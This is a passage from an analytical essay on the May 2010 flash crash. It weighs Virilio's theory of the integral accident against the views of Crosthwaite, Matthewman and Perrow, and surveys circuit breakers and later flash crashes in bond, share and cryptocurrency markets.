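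The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the halt and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, during the recovery. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash by itself. Investigators also found two sales at least as large in the previous year that had not caused a crash, although the program on 6 May sold unusually quickly.

In the stock market, many firms had switched off their trading systems, fearing a technical fault or a disaster they had not yet heard about. Official market makers still had to quote prices, so they offered to buy at one cent and to sell at $99,999.99, expecting nobody to accept. These were soon the only quotes left for some shares, and orders to trade at the best available price went through at those levels. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's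 jumped from about $34 to $99,999.99. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 300 different shares and funds traded at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, more than 20,000 in total.

According to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts in April 2015 against Navinder Sarao, a trader accused of placing thousands of futures orders that he planned to cancel. It is doubtful that his orders caused the 2010 flash crash.

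### Crosthwaite on systemic risk

In *Anticipations of the Accident*, the literary scholar Paul Crosthwaite (2010) puts Virilio's idea in economic terms. He calls the global accident "the realization of systemic risk", meaning the risk that trouble at a few banks will spread through the financial system and into the wider economy. Nobody can predict when or where such accidents will begin, but he thinks they will keep happening as long as the world economy is so closely connected.

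Crosthwaite, writing about modernist fiction, finds this kind of accident well before computers. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 helped synchronise markets, and the financial crises of 1873, 1890 and 1929 all damaged the wider economy. In 1904 the geographer Halford Mackinder warned that every social explosion would now echo from the far side of the globe. In Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent* (1907), a Russian diplomat plans to bomb the Greenwich Observatory because the whole world has heard of it, and he expects the newspapers to spread the fear.

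Crosthwaite's definition is an improvement because economists can study how losses pass from one bank to another. But computerised trading matters little under this definition, since the telegraph was already fast enough for losses to spread that way. The definition also separates the 2008 crisis, in which systemic risk materialised, from the flash crash, which brought down no bank. Virilio tended to conflate the two.

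In a later essay, *The Accident of Finance* (2011), Crosthwaite links financial panic to the fear of nuclear war, much as Virilio had done with his image of the cloud from Chernobyl. The comparison captures the dread of a sudden, inescapable disaster, but it explains less about how a crash happens. Investors who fear a crash sell their shares and help cause one, whereas fear of nuclear war has often made governments more careful.

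### Matthewman's test

In *Accidentology* (2013), the sociologist Steve Matthewman uses the flash crash to test Virilio's theory. He credits Virilio with drawing attention to the accidents that threaten highly connected societies, but finds that the theory describes "general conditions that do not exist".

Some of Matthewman's evidence is wrong, though the mistakes do not affect his main objections. He treats works that Virilio wrote before the flash crash of May 2010 as if they were about it. He also calls the crash the Dow's biggest one-day fall, but the record was for points lost at any moment within a day. The index dropped nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). It had lost more points by the close on 19 October 1987, from a much lower starting level.

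Matthewman objects first that people were able to halt trading, which is a good reply to Virilio's description of the casino economy as a machine that nobody can stop. But nobody in Chicago decided to stop the market on 6 May. Software applied a rule that people had written in advance, and traders then had five seconds to decide what to do. MacKenzie, who says he takes that long to blow his nose, accepts that five seconds was enough, but it troubled him that nobody in an online traders' forum disputed the description of it as "ample time".

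The people who switched off their own firms' trading systems during the flash crash made it worse, because their orders disappeared while others kept selling. When an exchange halts a contract, everyone stops trading it at once, and buy orders can build up before trading resumes. Whether human intervention helped or harmed the market therefore depended on how that intervention was organised.

The successful halt neither proves nor disproves that a much worse crash was possible. To call the flash crash a near miss, one needs a reason to think that the safeguard could easily have failed or the damage could easily have spread. There is some reason to think so, because the five-second halt applied to one contract on one exchange, while American shares traded on about fifty venues without a common safeguard of that kind. The older market-wide circuit breakers did not operate because the Dow fell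 only about 9%, short of the 10% threshold. However, CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, said that all its safeguards had worked as designed. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the recovery in futures supports its claim.

Matthewman also points out that the exchanges cancelled trades. This is one of his strongest points, because it shows that a market crash, unlike a shipwreck, can be partly reversed. But the remedy was incomplete, and an investor who sold at 55% below the earlier price got nothing back. Cancellation could also hurt someone who had bought a share at one cent and already sold it elsewhere, since that person now owed shares they no longer had. Traders who expect this may hesitate to buy in the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

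The recovery within the day is good evidence that the flash crash was not an integral accident. European exchanges had closed and Asian ones had not yet opened, so the disturbance had little time to spread. *Six Concepts for the End of the World*, a book of fiction inspired by Virilio, presents the flash crash as a model of a "local accident", alongside the Challenger disaster. But the timing of the crash was partly luck. If prices had hit bottom at 3:59 p.m. instead of 2:45 p.m., they would have become the closing prices, which funds use to value their holdings and lenders use to decide how much collateral to demand. Losses might then have spread overnight.

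Matthewman's argument that regulation was partly to blame is also persuasive. Accenture shares sold for a cent because a rule required market makers to quote a price, but not a realistic one. The machines then matched orders with those quotes as their designers intended. Virilio could answer that a trading technology includes its rules, which would preserve his claim that every technology brings its own accident. But regulators can change a rule without giving up the technology, so the accident would no longer be unavoidable.

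### Joining speed to capital

Matthewman's broadest complaint is that Virilio neglects wealth and so overlooks how the economic system itself produces crises. Armitage and Graham had tried to fill this gap in 2001 with *Dromoeconomics*. They quote Virilio calling himself a "physiocrat of speed", after the eighteenth-century French economists who traced wealth to agriculture. He added that nobody yet knew what a political economy of speed really meant.

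Armitage and Graham combine Virilio's ideas with Karl Marx's argument that capital must keep circulating. A manufacturer turns money into goods and sells the goods for more money, which can pay for the next round. If 100 of capital earns 5 in each round, one round a year brings in 5 and four rounds bring in 20, even if the profit is not reinvested. Owners of capital therefore have a reason to pay for faster transport and communication, and those who can afford the highest speeds gain an advantage over everyone else.

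The authors also discuss war, which they think has merged with trade. Their main example is Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford who became US defence secretary in 1961. He tried to make weapons cheaper by producing them in larger numbers and selling the surplus abroad. The example shows military planners thinking like manufacturers, but hardly supports the claim that trade has become "outright war". The argument also has little to do with stock exchanges.

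Still, Marx's point about circulation helps explain high-frequency trading. A market maker earns the gap between the price at which it buys a share and the price at which it sells. MacKenzie reports that this gap was sometimes 25 cents when humans did the trading and is now often one cent. A firm that earns a cent at a time needs a huge number of trades, and it must update its quotes before a faster firm takes advantage of them. If good news arrives, the fastest trader can buy from everyone still selling at the old price.

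Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the three days before the crash. When high-frequency traders were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty seconds. This is more precise evidence for Virilio's claim that speed is power than any he offered. But slower investors do not necessarily lose overall. MacKenzie judges that large funds almost certainly save more from cheaper trading than they lose to algorithms that detect and exploit their orders.

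### Normal accidents

MacKenzie explains the flash crash with a different theory of accidents, from the American sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow studied the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argued that some systems are bound to fail from time to time, however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily follow, which Perrow calls complex interaction, and they respond to each other with little slack or delay, which he calls tight coupling. Tight coupling leaves people without the time they need to work out what has gone wrong in such a complex system.

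Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, apply the theory in more detail. With colleagues, they conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020 and observed the work of Tyler Capital, a London trading firm. They argue that automated markets have both of Perrow's features. Thousands of traders follow different strategies on many connected exchanges, and their programs react to one another in millionths of a second.

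On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data for several shares ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while the direct feed it sold to trading firms was only 0.008 seconds late. As a precaution, firms compared the two feeds to check that their data were correct, and many programs automatically stopped trading when the feeds disagreed. This was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from a falling market. The official report concluded that the pauses did not play a dominant role in the crash, though some later researchers disagree.

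Perrow and Virilio both believe that accidents are inherent in technology, but Perrow's theory is more useful because he explains which technologies are dangerous and why. By his account, a market with slower reactions or fewer connections should be safer. Perrow also allows that a disaster may have another cause. He denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident and blamed wrongdoing by financiers, whereas Virilio called it the perfect integral accident.

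Perrow's theory has weaknesses too. MacKenzie notes that nobody has tested it very systematically. Complexity and coupling are matters of degree, so it is easy to find a high degree of both after a crash. The market was presumably almost as complex and tightly coupled on the two earlier occasions when it absorbed a sale of similar size, so the theory can explain why such crashes will happen occasionally but not why one happened on 6 May.

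Min and Borch are more hopeful than Perrow that careful organisations can reduce the danger. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading program in the United States. The program was still working normally, but after almost half an hour the firm decided to shut it down because staff could no longer watch it closely enough. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American firm, had lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes when old code began sending out millions of mistaken orders. Because losses can grow that quickly, even a cautious firm may need automatic protection against its own machines.

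Since prudence at one firm can harm the whole market, Min and Borch also suggest changing the rules for everyone. Regulators could limit how much trading firms borrow, or require market makers to stay in the market when prices fall. The New York Stock Exchange once required its official market makers, known as specialists, to do this in return for privileged information about other people's orders. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement in 2021 required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. A stricter duty would have a drawback, because a firm with a faulty program needs to be able to switch it off.

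### Later flash crashes

In June 2010, American regulators approved a circuit breaker for individual shares. The breaker halted trading in a share for five minutes on every exchange if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Regulators later replaced it with a ban on trading outside moving price bands. They also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%.

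Further flash crashes followed. In October 2014, the prices of US government bonds soared for six minutes and fell back in the next six, for no apparent reason. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares, fell far below the value of the shares they held. The new safeguards added to the confusion, because traders could not easily value a fund while trading in some of the shares it held was halted. Perrow had warned that safety devices can make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail.

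Market-wide circuit breakers halted American share trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Each halt gave investors fifteen minutes to think, but the reason for selling remained, and prices kept falling until later that month. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London entered an order incorrectly, and the bank's systems sold $1.4 billion of European shares before he could cancel it. Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8% but soon recovered most of the loss.

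None of these flash crashes set off a wider financial crisis. Min and Borch cite research that found an average of about fourteen much smaller ones every trading day, most of which go unnoticed. This is evidence against the idea that any sudden failure in a fast market will spread everywhere, but it cannot show how far safeguards, rather than luck, kept the crashes contained.

Cryptocurrency markets are a harder test because they have no common circuit breaker. Many exchanges lend to their customers and automatically close a customer's position when losses grow too large. These forced sales push prices down and can trigger more, much as portfolio insurance could in 1987. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such positions within about a day. Some smaller currencies briefly lost most of their value. American share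 prices rose the following Monday.
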